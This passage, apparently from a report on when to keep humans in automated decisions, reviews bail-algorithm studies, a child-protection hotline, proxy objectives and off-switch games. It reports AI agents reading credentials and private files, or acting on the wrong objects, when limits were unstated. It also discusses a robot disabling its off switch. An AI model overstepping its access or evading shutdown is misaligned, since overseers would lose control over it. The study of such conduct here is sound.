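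An earlier method, contraction, avoids this extension by using only recorded outcomes. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, then has the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Contraction cannot cover people whom even lenient judges detain, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls it a heuristic.

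Both methods assess a pattern of decisions and cannot show whether a particular override was right. Even the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to grade each judge reliably, so Angelova and colleagues report shares. Both methods also depend on how cases are assigned. For example, the best staff will have the worst outcomes if managers send them the hardest cases.

### What the judges' discretion achieved

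At the same release rates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people.

The lottery result has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The estimate that 90% did worse than the algorithm is more certain, and it changed little under most of the alternatives the researchers tried.

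| Analysis | Share of judges who did worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% |
| Line extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with limits for the remaining defendants | at least 87% |
| Each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% |
| Separate comparisons by race, age, education and seriousness of charge | at least 74% in every group |
| Machine-learning model in place of the city's points system | 95% |

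Luck does not explain the differences between judges either. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The mid-Atlantic figures are not a general estimate of how well people override algorithms, because other courts and other scores may give different results. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score, produced more errors than judges deciding alone.

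To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The stronger group contains every judge with less than a 90% probability of having done worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes some who did worse. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar politics and years of experience. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and no other background predicted a judge's group.

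The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the data the algorithm had. The two models had almost identical misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Whatever the judges added to the recorded data therefore improved the stronger group's decisions and worsened the weaker group's.

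Most of the harm seems to come from inconsistency. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Their predictable use of the algorithm's inputs accounts for 0.7 points of this gap, or 1.0 when the other facts in the report are included. No consistent use of those facts explains the remaining 2.5 points, and the judges generally decided from the report before the hearing began.

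The report contained useful facts that the algorithm ignored, such as details of the charge and warnings from pretrial officers. The weaker judges gave too little weight to these warnings and to charges of violence against an adult, both of which predict misconduct. They held an out-of-state address or a missing phone number against defendants, although neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

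Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and finances, and less to race. They also tended to have a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who pose the same risk, which is the study's measure of fairness. About a third of all the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm.

If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set for release rather than from knowing who is risky. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to order supervision before trial, and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. The weaker judges were more likely to require money for release. A city that gave the algorithm the stronger judges' private information, but let it choose only between release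 and detention, would lose any benefit from supervision and treatment.

### Aims that the measured outcome leaves out

So far we have assumed that a judge wants only to avoid misconduct by defendants. But a judge who overrides a score out of concern for a defendant's children is also weighing other consequences, which economists call omitted payoffs. Her decisions are then a poor guide to how likely she thought misconduct was.

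Suppose a judge rates the harm of misconduct at 10 and the harm of jailing a defendant at 1 in most cases. She then considers detention worthwhile when the risk of misconduct is above 10%. For a father who is the only carer of two children, she rates the harm of jail at 3, which raises the threshold to 30%. She releases him at a risk of 20% and detains a man without children at 12%. Both decisions are right by her weights, but in the comparison with the algorithm they count as a swap that increased expected misconduct, because she released the riskier man.

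An auditor can test this explanation by comparing the judge with the algorithm separately among carers and among everyone else. If she forecasts well but has a higher threshold for carers, she will still release the safer carers before the riskier ones. The bail study made separate comparisons of this kind by race, age, education and charge. A preference for releasing older defendants, for example, cannot explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm among defendants of similar age. But the study did not compare them among parents separately, so it cannot directly rule out the carer explanation.

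*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier comparison of bail judges with an algorithm, tackled omitted payoffs in several ways. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues chose a setting in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which leaves less room for other aims. When they simulated letting an algorithm make the decisions, it could cut either crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities, so a concern for racial equality was unlikely to explain the judges' results. The gains also held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges were sparing people with jobs or spouses from jail.

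These checks cover only the aims that researchers think of and have data on. Rambachan (2024) used the same data but made weaker assumptions about what the judges valued. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The 20% and 90% figures come from different courts and measure different things. The 90% includes every judge whose released defendants committed more misconduct than those the algorithm would have released, whereas the 20% is the minimum share of judges whose predictions are at fault even after allowing for a wider range of aims.

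Omitted payoffs are a good defence of an override if the person is allowed to pursue the omitted aim. Sentencing judges normally consider just punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, so a reoffending rate alone cannot show that a sentence was wrong. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city do not have that latitude. A bail judge who releases a risky defendant for the sake of his children may be acting humanely, but she is replacing the legislature's weights with her own. People who think those weights are wrong have a case for changing the law, which would then apply to every carer, not just those who come before a sympathetic judge.

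The defence also works only if the decisions fit the aim. A judge who wants to protect children should favour carers consistently and still tell safer carers from riskier ones. No stable aim explains why a judge would detain more people for a few shifts after hearing about somebody else's crime.

Sometimes an aim explains the overrides without justifying them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that Virginia judges' departures from an algorithm's sentencing advice varied with age, marital status, employment and race, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.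 The judges may have been protecting their jobs, an aim the misconduct rate doesn't measure, but no court would accept that as a reason to jail someone.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

Screeners at a child-protection hotline, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect the authorities should investigate, have more aims to balance than bail judges. Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score combines predictions of whether the authorities will place the child outside the home and whether someone will call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

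For a time, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros for families that had records, so the tool displayed some scores that were too low and others that were too high. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and checked whether the screeners had followed the wrong ones. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

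The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the calls they chose matched the scores more closely afterwards. They were also less likely to follow a score when it was wrong:

| Score on the screen | Calls investigated |
|---|---|
| 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, correct or too high | around 30% |
| Flagged for mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
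| Flagged for mandatory investigation by mistake | 57% |

The screeners were better at noticing missed danger than false alarms. Except when scores were highest, they treated calls with inflated scores much like calls with correct ones. Even then, they sent investigators to more than half of the families the tool had flagged by mistake.

The screeners' suspicions about the low scores seem to have been sound. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence also has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that the screeners closed. And the decision to open a case is a social worker's judgment, which may not match the actual danger to the child.

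Besides seeing the score, the screeners heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which hold hundreds of items on matters such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The fault affected the tool's queries but not the records, so a screener could find a family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero. The screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who joined later would do as well.

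The study cannot show how much of the screeners' information came from the call and how much from the records, and the difference matters for deciding what to automate. ExpertTest would count both as private information if the auditor matched calls on the faulty inputs, but a repaired tool would lack only what the caller said or how they said it. The screeners were still a useful safeguard while the fault lasted, because they could see the same facts without relying on the tool. They would have lost that access if the county had replaced the records on their screens with a summary drawn from the tool's inputs.

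Some overrides at the hotline would make sense even if the score predicted perfectly. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener should also consider the contents of the call, recent investigations and the resources available. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which uses data from the same hotline, says that an investigation burdens a family, while missing a real risk can lead to a child's death. It adds that the county cannot investigate all of the roughly 15,000 calls it receives each year. The probability that the authorities will remove a child from home measures neither harm directly. Suppose a screener sends a social worker to a family who are unlikely to lose their child but badly need help. An audit based on placements would record a false alarm, even if the visit did what she intended.

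The 2021 paper proposes filling gaps in the data with screeners' judgment. Where experts would consistently make the same decision about a type of case, that decision can stand in for an outcome nobody observed. The score could then reflect knowledge that placement records lack. But screeners may agree because they all recognise a danger, share a view of what justifies a visit, or share a prejudice. A model trained on their decisions would learn from all three without distinguishing them, and it would no longer be trained simply to predict placements.

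## Finding out whether removing the person changes the objective

Suppose a hospital stops asking doctors to sign off on its system's decisions about stomach bleeds. Patients will wait less and doctors will have more time. Whether anything else changes depends on what the doctors were adding to the decisions.

While a doctor reviews each decision, and changes it when she sees a reason to, the arrangement as a whole chooses

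$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A_h}\ \sum_{o} P(o\mid a,x,z)\,w_h(o)$$

Here $z$ stands for the case facts that only she can see, $w_h$ for the outcome weights she applies, and $A_h$ for the actions she allows. Without her, the system chooses

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A_s}\ \sum_{o} P(o\mid a,x)\,w_s(o)$$

using only the weights $w_s$ and the permitted actions $A_s$ that somebody has coded.

If the doctor supplied weights or limits that nobody had coded, removing her changes the objective to a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the intended one. If she supplied only case facts, the objective stays the same but the system makes worse choices. If she supplied nothing, or only what the system already held, removing her changes only speed and cost.

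Two different sets of weights can lead to the same decision in many cases. Thresholds of 4.8% and 16.7%, for example, lead to different decisions only for patients whose risk lies between them.

### A hundred patients and no beds

In the running example, a missed serious bleed has a weight of 20, and a needless admission has a weight of 1 on an ordinary day and 4 when beds are short. Suppose 100 patients arrive on a day when beds are short, each with a 10% risk of a serious bleed. Admitting them all means about 90 needless admissions, a weighted total of 360. Discharging them all means about ten missed bleeds, a weighted total of 200. By that day's weights, the hospital should discharge them all.

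Now suppose the doctors used to make this adjustment themselves and nobody told the system about it. Without them, the system still assigns a cost of 90 to the 90 needless admissions. Because 90 is less than 200, it admits everyone. This costs the hospital 360 instead of 200, a loss of 160, even though the predictions had no errors.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Cost by that day's weights |
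|---|---|---|
| Doctor applies the day's weights and asks about blood thinners | 12 | 176 |
| Doctor applies the day's weights but asks nothing | 0 | 200 |
| System alone, with ordinary weights | 100 | 360 |
| System alone, with ordinary weights and answers about blood thinners | 100 | 360 |
| Doctor approves whatever the system recommends | 100 | 360 |

Losing the doctor's question makes the result worse by 24, and losing her weights makes it worse by another 160. Giving the system the patients' answers would not help, because with ordinary weights no answer changes its choice. If the doctor was approving everything, the hospital loses nothing by removing her.

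The day's weights matter here because the system can't predict perfectly and has to choose which mistake to risk. If it could identify the ten patients with serious bleeds, it would admit those ten on any day.

The hospital could easily overlook the loss. The system now misses none of the serious bleeds among these patients, so the hospital's record on missed bleeds improves. The loss falls on the people who needed the beds, and they do not appear in the stomach-bleed data. Auditors checking the system's forecasts would find nothing wrong either.

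Avoiding the loss of 160 means sending home ten people with serious bleeds, and a hospital that saw this might decide that 4 was too high a loss to assign to a needless admission. The two options have equal total losses when that figure is about 2.2, so a doctor who considers a needless admission on a crowded day only twice as bad as usual would still admit everyone.

### Judgment that nobody has coded

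*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) illustrates the need for judgment with a bank that must approve or refuse a credit-card payment. The choice would be obvious if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. Because it doesn't know, someone has to work out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad to let a fraud through.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model of the choice between a safe action and a risky one, the safe action always pays $S$. The risky one pays $R$ if the state of the world is good and $r$ if it is bad. The two states are equally likely and $R>S>r$. The average of $R$ and $r$ is below $S$, so someone with no further information plays safe. A machine reveals the true state with probability $e$, which gives an expected payoff of

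$$\frac{e}{2}R+\left(1-\frac{e}{2}\right)S$$

because the decision-maker takes the risk only when the machine reports a good state.

The person's job is to spot hidden features that raise or lower $R$ by an amount $\Delta$. Let $S=6$, $R=10$, $r=0$ and $\Delta=6$. Without the machine, the risky action is worth 5 on average, and a hidden advantage raises this to 8, enough to change her mind. When the machine reports a good state, the risky action is worth 10, and a hidden drawback cuts this to 4. If nobody spots the drawback, following the machine's report yields 4 when 6 was available.

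The model does not separate facts from weights. A hidden drawback could be an event that the machine has no data on, or a consequence that nobody has assigned a weight. Only the missing weight would make the machine's objective differ from the intended one.

People can also leave decisions to a machine without anyone deciding to remove human oversight. In the model, a person oversees many kinds of decision, and the more kinds she watches, the fewer drawbacks she spots in each. Suppose there are two kinds, each with ten hidden drawbacks. Each drawback causes a loss of 10 in the first kind and 2 in the second. If she watches only the first kind, she spots 80% of its drawbacks and prevents a loss of 80. If she watches both, she spots half of the drawbacks in each and prevents a loss of 60. She does better to ignore the second kind, even though her input would have improved some of those decisions.

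Agrawal and colleagues say that the machine has "real authority" over the decisions a person ignores, although she keeps the formal authority. They also find that if high-stakes decisions become more common, she should concentrate on fewer kinds of decision and leave more to the machine. An organisation that makes its work more complex may therefore have less human judgment in some areas without changing its oversight rules.

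Another result concerns machines that designers tuned with a person in mind. Suppose a machine can report good states more often only by being wrong more often. When hidden features are large enough, better human judgment about drawbacks makes this tradeoff worthwhile, because the person will stop some of the risky actions. If an organisation later removes her, it should retune the machine, even if she never supplied any weights, because the settings assume she is there.

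### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

How much harm a proxy objective does depends partly on how far the system can pursue it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the machine could still improve its score by taking resources from it.

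Their example is a website that ranks content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the machine to increase only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. With illustrative starting values, and assuming that no feature can fall below zero, this is what happens:

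| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine's score rises throughout, but the value to the designers rises only at first, then falls below where it started. A short trial of the system without human editors could therefore look like a success.

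The paper's main theorem describes a worse outcome. For any level of value, however low, a machine that pursues a fixed proxy to the limit will eventually leave the person below that level if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that the person always prefers more of each feature, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second assumption typically holds when each extra unit of a feature adds less value for the resources it uses. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimising and that nobody changes its objective.

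Many automated decisions do not meet these conditions. The stomach-bleed system can only admit or discharge each patient, so its loss on those 100 patients cannot exceed 160 however well it optimises. The theorem is more relevant to a recommender or an AI agent, which can take many small steps away from what people want.

One remedy is for a person to update the objective at regular intervals. She checks the state of the world, then gives the machine a new objective or switches it off. In each new objective, she should name the features that currently give her the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement. When all four features reach 5, no exchange between them is worth making, so she should switch the machine off.

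Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee an improvement from this method only if the machine does not waste resources. If it could destroy a feature omitted from its objective for a negligible gain, the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. The machine must also move slowly enough for the person to react. A machine that works twice as fast moves twice as far between updates, so it needs them twice as often. A company that speeds up a system without reviewing it more often therefore reduces the person's influence on the objective, even if it never removes her.

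Another remedy is to make the machine hold every unmentioned feature constant, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. This is hard to build because the designers would have to protect many features they have not listed. Neither remedy requires a person to approve every action, but the result does support keeping someone who can change the objective.

### Agents that nobody told the rules

AI agents provide a more direct test, because researchers can remove one kind of information at a time. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs, from two existing benchmarks. They wrote seven versions of each task. One gave full instructions, and each of the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants. The context covers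 which files, sources and tools to use, so it is mostly case facts. The constraints are limits, such as which material the agent must not open.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each set of instructions. "Completion" means that the agent did the required work, "compliance" that it kept to the limits in the full instructions, and "success" that it did both. Tokens, the units of text that a model processes, are a rough measure of cost.

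| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
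| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as much work as before but nearly always broke a rule, and no combination of model and harness succeeded even once. Measuring only completion would have made the constraints look unnecessary. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest on average across the six incomplete versions.

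The problem often didn't show in the finished work. One agent created a storage bucket correctly in all six runs, three with full instructions and three without constraints, but it also read the account profile and root credentials only in the runs without constraints. In the access-log task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced identical reports in 12 runs, some with full constraints and some with ambiguous ones, although it broke the access rules in five of those runs.

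Missing context had a different effect. The agents used 55% more tokens and their success rate fell from 76.5% to 19.4%, so the missing facts did more than slow them down. The 300-second time limit explains little of the drop, since only 7% of these runs timed out and success was still just 20.9% among the rest. Most of the agents kept to the limits but failed to finish, as one would expect of a system that has the right objective and too few facts.

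The 4.7% figure needs careful reading because Huang and colleagues scored the agents on rules that nobody had told them, and some instructions steered them toward breaking those rules. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full version banned access to protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warned that one file exposed private account data. The version without constraints had neither the ban nor the warning, and its instructions were to use any validation material that looked useful. A conscientious human assistant with those instructions might well have opened the file too.

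The experiment therefore shows that the agents rarely kept to a limit that existed only in the user's mind. It does not show how often agents break unstated rules that they could reasonably have guessed. With full instructions, compliance was 98.7% even though nobody approved individual steps, so the written limits were enough in those runs.

The agents could ask questions, but nobody answered, so a run counted as unfinished even if the agent had sensibly stopped to ask. They asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, 15.6% with missing context and only 4.9% with missing constraints. An agent tends to get stuck and ask when it lacks a goal, but it can carry on without knowing its limits. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. Estimated success rose from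 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. Even this estimate is generous, because it ignores any rules the agent broke before asking.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found similar behaviour in cases where the agents had better reason to suspect that they were missing information. They gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, such as deleting old branches of a software project. Many versions were vague about what to do or which object to change. A careful agent could have noticed, for example, that "the old one" fitted several objects. In the runs where they acted, the agents acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and software. Signs that a mistake would affect a live, shared system barely made them less likely to act.

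### When the overseer has aims of her own

Removing a person's weights is harmful only if they were closer to the intended weights than the system's are. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) separates the strategic decision-maker, who chooses an algorithm and its aims, from the practical decision-maker, who has the final say in each case. For example, a government might choose an algorithm that recommends training for certain job seekers, while caseworkers decide who gets it. If the caseworkers can override the algorithm freely, the government has no control over the aims the service ends up pursuing. Even if they can change only a small share of decisions, a government that ignores how they will do so may choose the wrong algorithm.

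Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated this by training a classifier on house-price data, with penalties for relying on two sensitive features. The penalties represented the organisation's values. A wide range of other penalties would have changed no more than 1% of the decisions, so an overseer who can change 1% of decisions can make the system behave as though the organisation had quite different values. In another test, simulated overseers corrected some decisions to match the recorded outcomes. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but one of the two fairness measures got worse. The study used no real overseers and a test set of about 100 cases, so its results illustrate the argument but don't show how caseworkers behave.

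In the hospital, a doctor who is afraid of lawsuits might count a missed bleed as 100 instead of 20. When beds are short, her threshold for admission is 4/104, or 3.8%, so she admits all 100 patients, a loss of 360 under the hospital's weights. If the hospital codes its own weights for such days and removes her, the loss falls to 200. Removing her changes the objective and brings it closer to the intended one. The elected judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election may have had similar aims of their own.

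Overseers who share the organisation's aims can still fail to meet them because each has only part of the relevant information. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that caseworkers cannot meet a target for the whole population by looking only at their own clients. Similarly, a doctor with one patient in front of her may not know that the ward is full. The weight given to a needless admission depends on how many beds are free, and a central system may have a more accurate count than she does.

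However, the organisation does not have authority over every weight and limit. A doctor who insists on respecting a patient's refusal is upholding a decision that belongs to the patient, not replacing the hospital's aims with her own. If the hospital removed her to get closer to its own objective, it could lose the only way for such refusals to reach the system.

### Weights and limits that somebody could write down

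Once the hospital has decided that a needless admission counts as a loss of 4 when occupancy is above a certain level, it can code that rule so that doctors don't have to adjust for scarce beds each time. This eliminates the loss of 160. Agrawal and colleagues see automation in general this way. In their account, self-driving cars are possible because people can say in advance what a car should do in each situation, and the car can use prediction to identify which situation it is in.

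Agrawal and colleagues compare this kind of coding to writing a contract. A buyer and a seller could plan for a rise in the price of oil, but they may not think of it, or may decide that it is not worth the effort. Designers face a similar choice about which situations to plan for. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle both the most common situations, where people know the best action, and the rarest ones, where a default is as good as anything else. People would supply judgment in the situations that fall between these two.

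A machine can also learn from a person's interventions. Agrawal and colleagues note that rare events provide too few examples, privacy limits access to some data, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. The data must also include whatever led the person to intervene. Suppose beds are short on one day in ten, but the training data leave out occupancy. The data will show doctors admitting about 90% of patients at 10% risk and discharging the rest for no visible reason. A system that copies the usual decision will admit all patients at that risk, and will still lose 160 per 100 patients on every crowded day.

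Some limits on what institutions do are hard to write down because nobody notices them until someone gives an outrageous order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes show how a government can become less responsive when it needs its citizens less. Mckernon and Shovelain, in *Keep humans in the loop*, make a similar argument about everyday systems and warn against mistaking efficiency for better outcomes. If they are right, automating one post may change little, but automating all of them would remove limits that nobody has written into code. Laws might protect people instead, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*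 (2026) argues that something must enforce those laws, and if that is another AI, people depend on whether it cares about them. The argument for keeping people in these posts is plausible, but it rests on history and analogy. The discretion that lets an official refuse a cruel order also lets him act on prejudice. An organisation can't settle the matter by auditing one system, because ordinary cases contain few orders that anyone would refuse.

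### Diagnosing a particular system

An organisation that is considering removing a person can work through the following checks while she is still there.

1. Write down the intended weights and limits, and who has the authority to set each one. For some of them it may be the patient, the customer or the legislature.
2. Find out which weights and limits the system already has. A threshold of $t$ implies that a missed case is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm, so a threshold of 4.8% implies a ratio of about 20. For limits, compare what the system is able to do with what it may do.
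3. Run the system alone on past cases, including some from unusually busy days. Mark every case in which its choice differs from the final decision.
4. Give the system the facts that the person used in those cases and run it again. If it now makes the same choice as she did, she was supplying case facts. Removing her would leave the objective alone but make the decisions worse, unless the organisation can collect those facts another way.
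5. If the choices still differ, ask her how much larger the expected benefit would have to be for her to accept the system's choice. A definite answer suggests a weight. If no benefit would be enough, she is probably applying a limit. If she cannot give a consistent answer, she may have made a mistake.
6. Compare her weights and limits with the intended ones. If hers match and the system's do not, removing her moves the system away from the intended objective. If the system's match and hers do not, removing her brings it closer.
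7. If she changed few decisions, find out whether she was examining them. She may have had nothing to add, or too little time to add it.
8. Test situations that past cases may not contain, such as a patient who refuses treatment or an agent that comes across a file of passwords. If she and the system still make the same choices, removing her will probably change only speed and cost.
9. During any trial without her, record the steps the system takes as well as its results, and look for costs to people outside the data, such as patients waiting for a bed.
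10. Name someone who can change the weights and limits after she has gone. Set the interval between reviews by how much the system can do in that time.

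## Choosing which decisions go to a person

A person can't review every decision a busy system makes, even when she has useful facts, weights or limits to add, so an organisation has to choose which decisions reach her. The system could calculate each time whether asking her is worthwhile. Designers could also train it on past cases to recognise which decisions she makes better than it does, or write fixed rules about what she must see.

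### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the choice as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to her is $U$. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's aim is to get her as much value as possible, and it has three options:

- act at once, bypassing her, which gives her $U$
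- switch itself off, which gives her 0
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it or switches the robot off.

If she judges perfectly, she allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so proposing it is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ on average. A robot that doesn't ask has to settle on acting or stopping without knowing $U$, and the better of those is worth $\max(E[U],0)$. The value of asking is the difference:

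$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)$$

This difference is never negative. $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of always acting or always stopping. The difference is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. A system that acts without asking anyone gains 8 − 6 = 2 on average, more than the 0 it would get by stopping. A person who judges perfectly would block only the bad actions, raising the average to 8. Asking her is therefore worth 6, the average loss she prevents.

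The robot can be uncertain about $U$ because it lacks facts about the case or because it doesn't know how much weight the person gives them. An AI agent may not know whether a folder holds the only copy of some photographs, or it may know this but not how much the user cares about them. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot with the person's exact utility function could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a fact that the person had.

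### People who make mistakes

A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that the value of asking depends on the person's judgment as well as the robot's uncertainty. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and give the person separate error rates for good and bad actions. If she approves a share $g$ of the good actions and a share $b$ of the bad ones, asking her yields

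$$P(U\ge 0)\,g\,E[U\mid U\ge 0]+P(U<0)\,b\,E[U\mid U<0],$$

which in the example is $8g-6b$.

| Who decides | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 8.00 |
| Judge who errs 10% of the time either way | 90% | 10% | 6.60 |
| Person who approves 97% of requests whatever their value | 97% | 97% | 1.94 |
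| Person who approves every good action and 85% of the bad ones | 100% | 85% | 2.90 |

A judge can be quite unreliable and still be worth asking. In this example, asking her helps the robot until she blocks about 43% of good actions and approves about 43% of bad ones. But a judge whose answers are unrelated to the action's value is worse than no judge, because she sometimes blocks an action that is worth 2 on average.

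The last two people in the table both approve 97% of all requests, but asking one of them lowers the average value and asking the other raises it by almost half. To judge whether a person is worth consulting, an auditor therefore needs to know which requests that person refused as well as the approval rate.

For a robot with bell-curve beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide the value of asking into a benefit and a cost:

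$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs about $U$. The function $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action of value $U$, and its slope $\pi'(U)$ is how strongly her approval responds to that value. $C$ is the event that she overturns the robot's best guess. The benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty and her responsiveness, and the cost is the value that would be lost if she made her corrections at random. The indiscriminate approver has a slope of zero, so only the cost remains, and she does worse than the robot acting alone by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06.

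Interrupting her also causes some loss, which the designer should subtract from the value of asking. If that loss is 1 in the same units, asking the judge with 10% errors still yields 5.6. If interrupting her causes no loss, the robot should ask when the probability that the action is good is between 25% and about 96%. With a loss of 1, the range shrinks to between 33% and about 93%. Above the range the robot should act without asking, and below it the robot should stop.

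### Once the machine is certain

A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing from asking even a perfect judge, because it can already predict her answer. If she might make a mistake, asking lowers the expected value. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon reach the same result in a version where the person first reveals some of her preferences and the robot learns from them. They add that if communicating with her lowers utility at all, a robot that is certain of her preferences should never consult her, however good her judgment.

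This can do harm because a system can be certain and still be wrong. In the example, a robot that rounds its 80% confidence up to 100% will never ask, and each time it loses the 4.6 that the judge who errs 10% of the time would have added. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A version that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred to her, while three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A system therefore needs calibrated probabilities to decide when to ask, even if its best guesses are usually right.

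Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is a poor remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to accept oversight, but beyond a point it lowers the value the robot produces, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about $U$. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

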